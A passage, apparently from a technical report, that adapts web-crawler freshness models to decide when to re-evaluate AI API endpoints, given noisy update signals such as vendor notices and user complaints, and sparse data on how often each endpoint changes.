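The four waves of complaints described above give a rough idea of *precision*, the share of signals that follow a real change. Only the 2025 wave at Anthropic reflected a confirmed change to the API, so precision is 1/4, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.81. Anthropic's API had two false alarms in the 21 months from August 2024 to April 2026, or 1.1 a year, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.1. That period begins and ends with a false alarm, which inflates the rate, but counting smaller waves that the press ignored would raise it. The count also covers a whole company, and a single endpoint would usually have fewer false alarms.

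The same cases can't be used to estimate recall for complaints, because outsiders learned of these faults largely through user complaints, and changes that nobody complained about are missing from the record. The range in the table is a guess, as is every other entry not based on a count.

| Signal | Recall when an alias gets a new model | Recall for other changes | False signals a year | Usual delay |
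|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned model name | 0.5 to 1 | About 0 | About 0 | None |
| Changelog, filtered by endpoint | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 | Often none |
| Status pages and incident reports | About 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 | A day to seven weeks |
| User complaints | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 4 | Days to weeks |

If an endpoint changes 0.86 times a year, and these sources combined have a recall of 0.25 and produce one false signal a year, an evaluator would receive about 0.2 true signals a year. False signals would outnumber true ones almost five to one. The sources would also miss about 0.65 changes a year, so a year without a signal is only weak evidence that an old result is still current.

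## How should a schedule use unreliable update signals?

Retesting an endpoint after every changelog entry or wave of complaints wastes evaluations on false signals, but ignoring these signals and keeping to the calendar leaves results in use even when there is good evidence that they are stale. Busa-Fekete and colleagues worked out the best policy between these extremes for web crawlers. It treats each signal as if it made the stored copy older by a fixed amount, which is larger for more reliable signals. Their work covers only web pages, so the figures for endpoints below are original calculations.

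### How many days one signal is worth

The model splits an endpoint's changes into two independent Poisson processes. Each change produces a signal with probability λ, so signalled changes happen at a rate of λΔ. The remaining changes produce no signal and happen at a rate of

α = (1 − λ)Δ.

False signals arrive independently at rate ν. An outsider can't tell true signals from false ones and sees a single stream with rate

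γ = λΔ + ν.

The precision of the signals is λΔ/γ, and their recall is λ. (The paper prints "precision" for both, but the second should read "recall".)

Suppose the last full evaluation was t years ago and n signals have arrived since. The result is still fresh only if there has been no unsignalled change and all n signals were false. The first has probability exp(−αt). Each signal is false with probability ν/γ, independently of the others, so

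P(fresh) = exp(−αt)(ν/γ)ⁿ.

A signal therefore multiplies the probability of freshness by ν/γ. Waiting for a time β without any signal multiplies it by exp(−αβ). The two are equal when

β = −ln(ν/γ)/α,

so one signal counts as much as an extra time β without news. The *effective age* of the evaluation is t + nβ, and the probability that it is fresh is exp(−α × effective age).

Suppose an endpoint changes 2.2 times a year, half of its changes set off a wave of complaints, and another four waves a year occur without a change. Then α = 1.1, γ = 5.1 and ν/γ = 0.78, so each wave adds β = 0.243/1.1 = 0.22 years, or about 81 days, to the effective age. After 90 days and two waves, the effective age is about 251 days.

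If the signals are instead vendor notices with the same recall but only 0.1 false notices a year, one notice adds 2.3 years to an evaluation's effective age. The table shows the probability that a 90-day-old evaluation is still fresh.

| Signals in 90 days | Complaints (4 false a year) | Vendor notices (0.1 false a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Two | 0.47 | 0.005 |

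The formula assumes that each signal is true or false independently of the others. A hundred posts about one bad afternoon violate that assumption, and counting each post as a signal would make almost any result look stale. The evaluator should count the whole wave of posts as one signal and measure ν in waves as well.

### What silence is worth

An evaluator who ignores signals would estimate the probability that the result is still fresh after 90 days as exp(−Δt), or 0.58. An evaluator who has watched for complaints and seen none can raise that estimate to 0.76, the value in the first row of the table.

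Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of no change and no false signal during time t is exp(−Δt) × exp(−νt). The probability of no signal of any kind is exp(−γt). Dividing the first by the second gives

P(fresh | no signal) = exp(−(Δ + ν − γ)t) = exp(−αt).

How strongly silence indicates that a result is still current depends only on recall, the share of changes that produce a signal, because the false-signal rate cancels out. Silence is conclusive if every change produces a signal, but it becomes weaker evidence as recall falls and provides no evidence at zero recall.

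Watching for update signals helps the evaluator tell which results are more likely to be stale and test those first, but it doesn't change the average probability that a result is still fresh. In the example, 28% of 90-day periods have no complaints, 36% have one wave of complaints and the rest have more. Averaged over all of these periods, the probability of freshness is still 0.58.

The signals for API models typically seem to be weaker, so their absence is less informative. For an endpoint that averages 0.86 changes a year and whose signals have a combined recall of 0.25, a year without signals raises the probability of no change during that year from 0.42 to 0.52.

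The evaluator should use the signal's recall for changes that matter to the evaluation. This recall is probably low for weakened safeguards. If only one such change in 20 leads to complaints, 90 days without complaints raise the figure in the main example only from 0.58 to 0.60.

### When to retest

Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the best policy retests each endpoint when its effective age reaches a fixed threshold, ι. The reason is the same one that makes equal gaps best in a schedule without signals. If some gaps end when the result is 20% likely to be fresh and others end at 60%, shortening one of the first kind by a day and lengthening one of the second by a day improves freshness. Every gap should therefore end at the same probability of freshness, and so at the same effective age.

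For the example endpoint, a threshold of one year gives two evaluations a year on average. The next evaluation is due at these times:

| Waves of complaints since the last evaluation | Months from the last evaluation to the next |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| One | 9.4 |
| Two | 6.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four | 1.5 |
| Five | At once |

If the new due date has already passed when a wave arrives, the evaluator retests immediately. This schedule gives an average freshness of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for testing every six months. The gain is about what 0.15 extra evaluations a year would bring.

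Vendor notices help far more. At two evaluations a year, they raise freshness to 0.72, which would take 3.1 evaluations a year without signals. The threshold for retesting is then about nine months. One notice adds 2.3 years to the time counted since the last evaluation, so the evaluator retests after every notice, and after nine months without one. Any signal justifies an immediate retest if the time it adds is at least as long as the threshold.

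### What one more evaluation is worth

With several endpoints, the evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget. As in the schedule without signals, every endpoint that receives evaluations should have the same marginal value, Λ. With signals, the marginal value is

V(ι) = μ(w(ι) − exp(−αι)ψ(ι)).

ψ is the average time between evaluations when the threshold is ι, and w is the average amount of that time when the result is fresh. One more evaluation creates an extra gap, which adds w of fresh time. To make room for it, the other gaps must shrink by ψ in total. They lose this time from their ends, when the result is fresh with probability exp(−αι), so the loss of fresh time is ψ exp(−αι). V is the net gain, w − ψ exp(−αι), multiplied by the endpoint's weight.

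For the example endpoint at two evaluations a year, ψ is six months and w is 3.8 months. At the threshold, the result is fresh with probability 0.33, so shortening the other gaps subtracts 0.33 × 6, or 2.0 months. One more evaluation therefore adds a net 1.8 months of fresh time, before weighting.

To calculate ψ, the evaluator adds up the time spent with no signals, with one signal, with two, and so on. With i signals, the effective age reaches the threshold when the actual age is ι − iβ, so time with i signals counts only up to that point. The probability that exactly i signals have arrived by time s is exp(−γs)(γs)ⁱ/i!. Integrating this from 0 to ι − iβ gives

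ψ(ι) = Σ (1/γ) Pᵢ(γ(ι − iβ)),

where Pᵢ(m) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean m is greater than i. The sum runs from i = 0 to the largest i for which iβ is no more than ι. In the example, the average six-month gap consists of 2.3 months without complaints, 2.1 after one wave, 1.3 after two and 0.2 after three, with small rounding differences.

For w, the evaluator multiplies by the probability of freshness, exp(−αs)(ν/γ)ⁱ, before integrating. The result is

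w(ι) = Σ (νⁱ/(Δ + ν)ⁱ⁺¹) Pᵢ((Δ + ν)(ι − iβ)).

Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive the same formulas with a longer proof by induction. They also test shortcuts that keep only the first one or two terms, because a search engine must calculate V for an enormous number of pages. An evaluator with a few hundred endpoints can calculate the full sums in a spreadsheet.

The general formula becomes simpler in two special cases. If an endpoint has no signals, ψ = ι and w = (1 − exp(−Δι))/Δ, which gives the earlier formula for V(t). If there are signals but none are false, β is infinite. As soon as one arrives, the result is certainly stale and V rises to μ/Δ. Until then,

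V(t) = μ[(1 − exp(−Δt))/Δ − exp(−αt)(1 − exp(−γt))/γ].

V never exceeds μ/Δ. If the evaluator is certain that two equally weighted endpoints have changed, it should therefore retest the one that changes less often, because the new result will stay valid for longer.

This limit also means even a perfectly reliable signal may not justify a test. In the three-endpoint fleet, the fastest endpoint changes 6.3 times a year, so its V is at most 1/(3 × 6.3), or 0.053. With a budget of two evaluations a year, Λ is 0.080. Because V stays below Λ, the best schedule never tests this endpoint, even when its provider announces a change. Evaluators who find this unacceptable need a minimum testing frequency, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues also suggest for web pages.

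### Choosing the next evaluation

The thresholds keep to the budget only on average, so several signals in one month could make more evaluations due than the evaluator can run. Busa-Fekete and colleagues solve this by extending the rule that Richoux described. Whenever a slot becomes free, the evaluator calculates each endpoint's effective age, uses it to compute V, and tests the endpoint with the highest V.

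In the fleet with a slot every two months, the slowest endpoint got its turn ten months after its last evaluation, when its V was 0.037. The middle endpoint, which changes 2.2 times a year, had been evaluated two months earlier. Suppose the middle endpoint now has complaints like those in the example.

| Signals about the middle endpoint in two months | Its V | Endpoint that gets the slot |
|---|---|---|
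| None | 0.003 | Slowest |
| Two waves of complaints | 0.025 | Slowest |
| Three waves of complaints | 0.038 | Middle |
| One vendor notice instead | 0.13 | Middle |

Three waves are just enough to take the slot from the slowest endpoint, and would occur in about 5% of two-month periods. The postponed endpoint can still get a later slot because its V continues to rise.

Using signals badly can be worse than ignoring them. The next table shows the fleet's mean freshness with a total of six evaluations a year.

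| Signals and how the evaluator uses them | Mean freshness |
|---|---|
| Complaints about the middle endpoint, retest after every wave | 0.54 |
| No signals, or signals ignored | 0.62 |
| Complaints about the middle endpoint, discounted as in the model | 0.63 |
| Vendor notices about the middle endpoint, used as in the model | 0.66 |
| Perfect signals about all three endpoints | 0.85 |

An evaluator who retests after every wave of complaints uses 5.1 of the six evaluations on the middle endpoint. That endpoint's freshness rises to 0.82, but the remaining 0.9 evaluations are best used on the slowest endpoint, which leaves none for the fastest. The last row gives the upper limit, where signals are perfect. The evaluator can then retest the two slower endpoints after every change, which takes 2.6 evaluations a year, and the fastest after 54% of its changes.

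### When two sources report the same change

An evaluator may watch both vendor notices and complaints. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention that the model extends to several independent sources but don't work out the formulas. Notices and complaints are not independent in this sense, because one change can produce both.

Suppose each change leads to complaints with probability λ₁ and to a notice with probability λ₂, independently of each other. Changes then split into four independent Poisson processes: those followed by both signals, only complaints, only a notice, or neither. The rate of changes that produce no signal is

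α = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)Δ.

For the example endpoint, with both recalls at 0.5, each process has a rate of 0.55 changes a year. The evaluator treats complaints that begin within two weeks of a notice as a joint report. Unrelated complaints follow a false notice within two weeks about 14% of the time, so 0.1 false notices a year produce 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014 false joint reports a year.

| Report | Real changes a year | False reports a year | Probability that it is false | Freshness after 90 days with one such report |
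|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 0.55 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Notice only | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Both within two weeks | 0.55 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

If neither source reports anything for 90 days, the probability of freshness is exp(−0.55 × 90/365), or 0.87. Each report multiplies this probability by the probability that the report is false. The result has small errors because the two-week window is approximate.

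Complaints without a notice are now weaker evidence of a change, since a real change would have produced a notice half the time. Multiplying the two single-source figures, 0.78 and 0.083, gives 0.065 for a joint report. The correct figure is 0.025, so a joint report is stronger evidence than multiplying would indicate.

This extra strength disappears if people complain because they have read the notice. Suppose half of all false notices lead to complaints, just as half of all real changes do. There would then be 0.05 false joint reports a year and 0.05 false notices without complaints. Either kind of report would be false with probability 0.05/0.60, or 0.083, so the complaints would add no evidence beyond the notice. For the same reason, a news story that only repeats users' posts shouldn't count as a second source.

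### How reliable web signals turned out to be

Search engines have more experience with update signals than model evaluators do. Many websites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can give the date each page last changed. Kolobov and colleagues, who proposed the growing penalty for missed changes, used sitemaps and other signals for 4% of the pages in their data. They assumed that these signals reported every change and were never false.

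Under that assumption, a crawler needs no timetable for those pages. After each signal, it visits the page with a fixed probability p, chosen to fit the budget. A page is then fresh a fraction p of the time, because it stays fresh after a visit until the next change. For the growing penalty, the best p is proportional to μ/Δ, up to a maximum of 1. On the pages with signals, this policy's penalty was at least 50% lower than that of policies that ignored the signals.

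However, Kolobov and colleagues calculated the saving from formulas that also assume perfect signals, so the saving doesn't show that the signals were good. Their supplement describes the signals only as near-complete, because website owners and the researchers defined a change differently.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the sitemaps of the same pages and found precision below 0.2 and recall below 0.5. The complaints in the example, with a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.5, are slightly better than these supposedly perfect signals. Sitemaps for a wider set of pages were more reliable, but very few pages had both precision and recall above 0.8. The disagreement may again come partly from definitions, because the two teams used different private rules for what counts as a change.

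The definition of a change can matter a great deal. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examined 396 cases in which a web page had changed within 24 hours. A language model classified only 34.3% of the changes as ones that would make a stored answer factually wrong. In a separate test that compared actual answers, 17.2% of page changes led to an error.

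An evaluator who counts only changes that affect safety should treat accurate notices of other changes as false signals. If, for illustration, 34.3% of the example endpoint's changes affect safety, the relevant change rate falls from 2.2 to 0.75 a year, and the false-signal rate for vendor notices rises from 0.1 to 0.82. A 90-day-old evaluation with one notice then has a 0.62 probability of still being fresh, compared with 0.06 when every change counts.

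Google has a simpler way to handle unreliable sitemaps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Drop Support For Sitemaps Ping Endpoints In 6-Months* quotes Google's documentation, which says it uses a page's stated date only if such dates are "consistently and verifiably" accurate. Some website software gives every page the current date, which makes the dates useless. In June 2024 Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google either trusts a site's dates or doesn't. Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) cites internal studies in announcing the end of sitemap pings, which let anyone submit a sitemap without proving who they were.

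### Does discounting signals work?

In simulations of a web crawler, Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared ignoring signals, trusting them fully, and discounting them for unreliability. The crawler could make 100 visits per unit of time to between 100 and 10,000 pages. Per unit of time, each page changed 0 to 1 times and had 0.1 to 0.6 false signals. Recall, the share of real changes that produced a signal, was close to 0 for many pages and close to 1 for many others.

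Discounting the signals gave the freshest results in almost every case. Fully trusting them worked worse as the number of pages grew, because the crawler used scarce visits on pages with many false signals. The shortcut formulas worked well when visits were plentiful, but lost the benefit of the signals when there were many pages for each visit.

In simulations without false signals, when the crawler had 100 pages to cover, it visited those with good signals less often and gave the spare visits to other pages. With 300 pages, it visited some pages with good signals, mainly fast-changing ones, more often than a schedule without signals would. Visiting a fast-changing page without a signal is a poor use of a visit, but a signal lets the crawler visit just after a change.

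A second test used importance scores and change rates from 100,000 real pages, with simulated changes and signals. One rule tested, similar to Google's, was all-or-nothing: it treated signals as reliable if their precision was above 0.7 and their recall above 0.6, and ignored the rest. This rule was nearly as accurate as full discounting when the crawler knew the signals' true precision and recall, but it lost more accuracy than discounting did when those values contained random errors.

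An evaluator who wants a simple rule can therefore divide signals into those to trust and those to ignore, but shouldn't copy these cut-offs. The vendor notices in the example have a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.5, so an evaluator using the cut-offs would ignore them, even though they raise freshness from 0.61 to 0.72 at two evaluations a year. A notice is worth acting on, but the evaluator still needs regular tests because half of the updates come without one.

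Both tests generated changes from the Poisson model, so they couldn't show whether real changes follow it. The strongest evidence comes from a live web test in which Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared their method with one that ignored signals, using two randomly selected sets of about a billion pages each. On the affected websites, their method used roughly 10 to 20% fewer visits to refresh pages, depending on how noisy the sitemaps were, and freshness stayed the same or improved. A similar reduction for the fleet would free about one evaluation a year, but the signals available for API models may be better or worse than sitemaps.

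### Signals that arrive late

The model assumes that a signal arrives at the moment of change. Busa-Fekete and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification for most web pages because the delay is short compared with the days between changes. But for API models, complaints and incident reports can take weeks to arrive.

A late signal can make a new evaluation look stale. Suppose a provider changes an endpoint on 1 March, the evaluator tests it on 10 March, and complaints about the change appear on 15 March. The 10 March result already covers the change, but the basic model would add 81 days to the result's age.

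Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose ignoring any signal that arrives within a set time after a visit. In their simulation with 100 pages, this recovered almost all the freshness lost to delays. With many more pages for the same number of visits, delays made little difference because the signals were less useful even without them.

If complaints usually take three weeks to appear, an evaluator can ignore those that arrive in the first three weeks after a test. At two evaluations a year, this rule discards about 12% of complaints, and at five a year, about 29%. Some of the discarded complaints will be about changes made after the test, so a longer window isn't always better.

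Delays also make silence less reassuring, since nobody has yet had time to report the latest changes. If every signal takes a time d to arrive, silence is evidence only about changes that happened at least d ago. For an evaluation of age t, the probability of freshness without signals becomes

exp(−α(t − d)) × exp(−Δd).

With a three-week delay, the figure for the example endpoint after 90 quiet days falls from 0.76 to 0.72.

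When a notice gives the date of a change, as Anthropic's status notice of 9 September 2025 did for two of that summer's faults, an evaluator can compare that date with the date of each test. The evaluator needs to apply a waiting period only to undated signals.

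## How can change rates and signal quality be estimated from few observations?

The schedules so far assume that each endpoint's change rate, and the recall and false-signal rate of its update signals, are known. In practice an evaluator has to estimate them, often from its own past evaluations. A new evaluation shows at most whether the endpoint has changed since the last one, not how many times. Good estimators exist for the same problem in web crawling, but they were designed for far more data than an evaluator has. The endpoint figures below are original calculations.

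### Why counting changes gives too low a rate

The obvious estimate of the change rate, detected changes divided by years of observation, is too low because several changes between two evaluations count as one. If an endpoint is expected to change x times between evaluations, each evaluation has a 1 − exp(−x) chance of detecting a change. For an endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year and is tested every six months, x is 1.1 and the estimate approaches 1.3 changes a year over time, which is 39% too low.

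Running more evaluations at the same spacing doesn't reduce this error, since they still miss the same share of changes. Cho calculates that a crawler must visit a page about five times as often as it changes to keep the error below 10%. For the example endpoint, that means more than ten full evaluations a year.

Cho's correction looks at the gaps without a change. Each gap passes without one with probability exp(−x), so if n₀ out of n gaps show no change, a natural estimate is x = −ln(n₀/n). This is infinite if every gap contains a change, so Cho adds a half to both numbers:

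x = −ln((n₀ + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)).

Suppose an evaluator has tested an endpoint six times at six-month intervals, and three of the five gaps contain a change. Counting one change for each of those gaps gives 3 changes in 2.5 years, or 1.2 a year. The corrected estimate is −ln(2.5/5.5) = 0.79 changes per gap, or 1.6 a year.

Cho tested the correction on web pages crawled daily, using only one visit a week to make the estimates. For 83% of pages, the correction came closer to the rate in the daily data than simple counting did. It also cut the average bias from more than 35% to about 15%.

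When the gaps have different lengths, the evaluator can use maximum likelihood, which picks the rate that makes the observed pattern most probable. That rate solves

Σ t_c/(exp(Δt_c) − 1) = Σ t_u,

where t_c stands for the length of each gap with a change and t_u for the length of each gap without one. A spreadsheet can find Δ by trial and error. In each row below, six evaluations over 30 months found three changes.

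| Gaps with a change (months) | Gaps without a change (months) | Simple count, per year | Maximum likelihood, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6, 6, 12 | 3, 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 6, 12 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The estimate is highest in the middle row because the evaluator has seen the endpoint stay unchanged for only six months in total, compared with 18 in the last row.

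A complete changelog with dates gives more information. Suppose it shows that in the three six-month gaps with changes, the last change came one, two and three months before the next evaluation. Adding these six months to the two unchanged gaps gives 18 months of quiet time. Cho's method for dated changes divides an adjusted count by this quiet time. With X changed gaps out of n, the adjusted count is (X − 1) − X/(n ln(1 − X/n)), which is 2.65 here, so the estimate is 1.8 changes a year.

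All these formulas assume the evaluator can tell whether the endpoint changed. If random variation between runs hides some changes, the estimates are too low.

Even with perfect detection, five gaps between evaluations give only a rough estimate of the change rate. If three of the five gaps contain a change, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 5.9 changes a year. Cho finds that, for a fixed number of observations, estimates are most precise when about 1.5 changes are expected in each gap. At 0.86 changes a year, the overall rate in the log probability study, that means one evaluation every 21 months, so six evaluations would take almost nine years. Shorter gaps give less information per evaluation but more per year. Even with constant monitoring, the estimated rate still has an error of about 50% after four changes.

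### Learning the rates while using them

An evaluator can't measure for nine years before setting a schedule. *Learning to Crawl* (Upadhyay, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2019) studies a crawler that has to learn change rates while keeping its copies fresh. The crawler is given each page's request rate and upper and lower limits on the change rates. Each visit shows only whether the page has changed.

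In their method, explore-then-commit, the crawler first visits every page equally often for a time τ. It then estimates the rates, calculates a schedule with the formula from Azar and colleagues, and keeps to it until the end of the period, T. The researchers measure the crawler's *regret*, the expected number of fresh results it loses compared with a crawler that knew the rates from the start.

The loss during exploration is at most Aτ, where A depends on the number of requests. Afterwards, the crawler loses freshness because its estimates are wrong. This loss grows with the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so it is at most about BT/τ for some constant B. The total, Aτ + BT/τ, is smallest when τ = √(BT/A), where it equals 2√(ABT). If the period is four times as long, the total loss doubles, so the average loss per year halves.

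The constants make this guarantee useless for a small fleet. The three-endpoint fleet has six evaluations a year and limits of 0.4 and 6.3 changes a year. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an exploration period of about 400 years for a ten-year plan.

Testing everything in the fleet equally often works nearly as well as testing at the best rates, so an evaluator can do this for several years while collecting data.

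Upadhyay and colleagues also prove that a crawler can't learn a page's change rate if it lets the gaps between visits grow too quickly. An evaluator that dropped an endpoint from its schedule because it had overestimated the change rate would therefore never discover the error.

One remedy is to keep exploring. Upadhyay and colleagues simulated a variant in which the crawler re-estimates the rates after each phase and always divides a fixed share of its budget equally among all pages. This did worse than explore-then-commit when there were few phases and better when there were many. An evaluator that set aside 20% of six evaluations a year in this way would test each endpoint in the fleet at least once every two and a half years.

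The researchers' main experiments excluded pages that had changed at every visit or at none. An evaluator with two or three results per endpoint will often see both patterns.

Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2021), in *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages*, offer estimators that stay finite in such cases and take almost no computing. If p is the average number of visits a year, their simplest one is

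Δ = p × (visits with a change)/(visits + 1 − visits with a change).

Another estimator adjusts its previous estimate after every visit. It adds ηp if the page has changed, where η is a small step size, and otherwise reduces the estimate by a fraction η. A third estimator adds momentum, so a run of similar results moves the estimate faster. This helps when visits are rare compared with changes.

These formulas assume that tests happen at random times, so they can be wrong when tests follow a fixed schedule. For an endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year and is tested exactly every six months, the simplest formula's estimate would converge to 4.0 changes a year. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem. It is slower to compute, which matters for a search engine with billions of pages but not for twenty endpoints.

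Avrachenkov and colleagues also simulated a crawler that recalculated its schedule after every 50 visits to each page, and its visit rates moved towards the optimal rates. An endpoint evaluated twice a year would take 25 years to reach 50 evaluations, so evaluators should revise their schedules long before their estimates are accurate.

### Measuring the quality of signals

The total rate of signals, γ, is easy to estimate because the evaluator sees every signal. It is harder to find out how many signals are true and how many changes produce no signal.

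Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that estimates of a signal's precision and recall are biased when they are based on counting gaps between evaluations. This method estimates precision as the share of gaps with a signal that also contain a change, and recall as the share of gaps with a change that also contain a signal. A false signal and an unsignalled change can fall in the same gap, and the evaluator then counts them as a correctly signalled change.

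The error can be very large. In the earlier example, complaints have a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.5, and the endpoint changes 2.2 times a year. With six-month gaps, nearly every gap contains a complaint and two thirds contain a change, so the simple method would estimate a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.95.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues instead fit the signal model to the data. For a gap of length t with n signals, the probability of no change is

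exp(−(αt + αβn)),

where α is the rate of unsignalled changes and β is the time that one signal adds to the effective age. (Their appendix gives this as the probability of a change, which is a misprint.) Maximum likelihood finds the values of α and αβ that best explain which gaps contained changes. The rest follows:

- precision = 1 − exp(−αβ)
- Δ = α + γ × precision
- recall = γ × precision/Δ

In tests on simulated histories, the errors were around 0.0001, but each history contained roughly 5,000 to 50,000 changes. An evaluator has far too little data to fit the model to a single endpoint. It would have to fit the model to all of a provider's endpoints together, assuming that a type of signal, such as the provider's changelog, is equally reliable for all of them.

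### Borrowing data from other endpoints

Avrachenkov and colleagues tested their estimators on a Wikipedia page that changed 4,043 times in five months. Chauvin and colleagues found only 37 changes across all their endpoints in a similar period.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 endpoints twice a year, and each endpoint changes 0.86 times a year on average. After a year, the evaluator has 40 gaps between tests, about 14 of which contain at least one change. This is enough data to estimate the average rate at between about 0.5 and 1.5 changes a year, but it includes only two yes-or-no observations of whether any single endpoint changed.

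Google had a similar problem with newly discovered pages. In a simulation by Grimes and Ford (*Estimation of Web Page Change Rates*, 2008), most of the first 10 to 15 estimates for a page were made when the crawler had seen a change at every visit or at none. Maximum likelihood gives no finite, positive rate in either case. They therefore gave every new page two invented observations, chosen to imitate the spread of change rates across the web. For these, *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh*, a later paper by Grimes, Ford and Tassone, used a change after one hour and no change after 57 hours.

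An evaluator can do the same with a *gamma-Poisson model*. It assumes that the change rates of one provider's endpoints follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. If a monitor then sees k changes on one endpoint in t years, the updated estimate for that endpoint is

(a + k)/(b + t).

The provider's other endpoints therefore count as *a* extra changes in *b* extra years. With yes-or-no data, the evaluator multiplies the curve by exp(−Δt) for each gap without a change and by 1 − exp(−Δt) for each gap with one, then takes the average.

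For example, Fireworks endpoints averaged 2.2 changes a year in the log probability study. Setting a = 1 assumes that rates differ between endpoints by about as much as the average, and gives b = 1/2.2, or 0.46 years. The table applies these values to a Fireworks endpoint tested six times, six months apart, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Gaps with a change | Changes a year, from this endpoint alone | Changes a year, pooled with Fireworks |
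|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | No estimate | 2.2 (0.06 to 8.1) |
| None of five | 0 (0 to 1.5) | 0.3 (0.01 to 1.2) |
| Three of five | 1.6 (0.3 to 5.9) | 1.9 (0.5 to 4.4) |
| All five | 4.8 (1.3 to no limit) | 5.2 (1.6 to 12) |

Pooling removes the zero and the infinite limit, either of which would make a testing schedule unworkable. An evaluator who believed an endpoint's change rate was zero would never test it again. But the interval for an endpoint with three changed gaps still covers more than an eightfold range after two and a half years of testing.

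The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the Fireworks average comes from only nine changes. The monitoring data allow an average anywhere from 1.0 to 4.2, which puts the estimate for three changed gaps between 1.5 and 2.2. The value of a is also a guess. The monitors may also count changes that a safety evaluation would not detect, so the evaluator should replace the Fireworks figures with its own once it has enough.

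### What a wrong rate costs

With intervals this wide, an evaluator should expect some of its estimated rates to be wrong by a factor of two. The next table shows how such errors affect the three-endpoint fleet. In each case, the evaluator calculates the best schedule from the wrong rates, while the endpoints change at their true rates of 0.4, 2.2 and 6.3 times a year.

| Error in the estimated rates | Mean freshness, six evaluations a year | Mean freshness, two evaluations a year |
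|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Slowest endpoint's rate halved | 0.616 | 0.412 |
| Slowest endpoint's rate doubled | 0.617 | 0.413 |
| Fastest endpoint's rate halved | 0.620 | 0.398 |
| Fastest endpoint's rate doubled | 0.610 | 0.415 |
| All rates halved | 0.616 | 0.387 |
| All rates doubled | 0.575 | 0.406 |
| Rates ignored, equal testing | 0.606 | 0.383 |

Most of these errors worsen the result by less than 0.02. With six evaluations a year, halving the fastest endpoint's estimated change rate makes almost no difference, because an endpoint gets about 2.5 evaluations whether it changes 3.15 or 6.3 times a year.

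Errors in the estimated change rates do the most harm when they move an endpoint towards or across the cut-off. If the evaluator estimates every rate at twice its true value, the fastest-changing endpoint seems almost impossible to keep fresh and gets 0.5 evaluations a year instead of 2.5. Mean freshness is then 0.575, which is worse than testing every endpoint equally often. Guaranteeing each endpoint at least one evaluation a year would recover part of the loss, raising mean freshness to 0.593. With only two evaluations a year, the danger is underestimating the rates. An evaluator that estimates every rate at half its true value spends more than a quarter of its budget on an endpoint whose results go stale within weeks.

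Mean freshness also does not show how long some results stay stale. Grimes and colleagues simulated a page that changes once a day on average. A crawler given this rate would visit every eight hours, so its copy could never be stale for longer than that. When the crawler estimated the rate as it went, the copy was stale for eight hours or more in 9.1% of the intervals between visits. Over a simulation twelve times as long, the share fell to 3.8%.

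### What an evaluator misses by testing only after signals

Update signals reduce the number of evaluations needed, but they also affect what the evaluator can learn. Suppose one endpoint changes 2.2 times a year and its provider announces half of the changes, while another changes 1.1 times a year and its provider announces all of them. If each provider also issues 0.1 false notices a year, both endpoints produce 1.2 notices a year.

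An evaluator that tests only right after each notice can hardly tell these endpoints apart. It finds a change in 96% of its tests on the first endpoint and 92% on the second. After 20 tests, which would take almost 17 years, it would expect to have found about 19 changes on the first and 18 on the second. Every change it found on either endpoint would have come with a notice, so the provider's changelog would seem complete.

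A test during a quiet period is much more informative. After six months without a notice, it has a 42% chance of finding a change on the endpoint with unannounced changes and no chance on the other endpoint.

Testing only after notices also distorts the estimated change rate. The maximum-likelihood formula for irregular gaps assumes that the evaluator chose test dates without knowing anything about when changes happened. If the evaluator tests the first endpoint only after notices, nearly every gap ends with a change, and the estimate converges to about 9 changes a year instead of 2.2. The signal model of Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoids this bias because it accounts for the number of signals in each gap, but without quiet tests it needs a very long record to distinguish the two endpoints.

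The mistake can also persist because an evaluator who concludes that the changelog is complete has no reason to test when no changes are announced, and so never sees the unannounced changes that would reveal the error. With the correct recall of 0.5 and two evaluations a year, the best schedule tests the first endpoint after about nine months without a signal, and such tests make up 40% of its evaluations. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the recall should therefore fix the dates of some evaluations in advance and run them whether or not a signal arrives.

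## When should a cheap change test come before a full evaluation?

Vendor notices and user complaints can signal an update at no cost to the evaluator, while a change test costs money to run. The evaluator sets the test's alarm threshold and how often it runs. A lower threshold misses fewer changes but raises more false alarms, and more frequent testing shortens the wait between a change and its alarm. An alarm shows only that outputs have changed, so the evaluator still has to decide whether to pay for a full evaluation. The figures below for endpoints and the fleet are original calculations.

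### From thousands of tests to a few alarms

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. If the evaluator raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, an endpoint that never changes will cause about 438 false alarms a year. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about nine. To average one false alarm in ten years, the rate has to be 1 in 87,600.

One solution is to raise an alarm only when a result is very extreme, as Chauvin and colleagues did with their rule of 12 standard deviations. This kind of rule, called a Shewhart chart, judges each result alone, so a small but lasting shift can go unnoticed for months.

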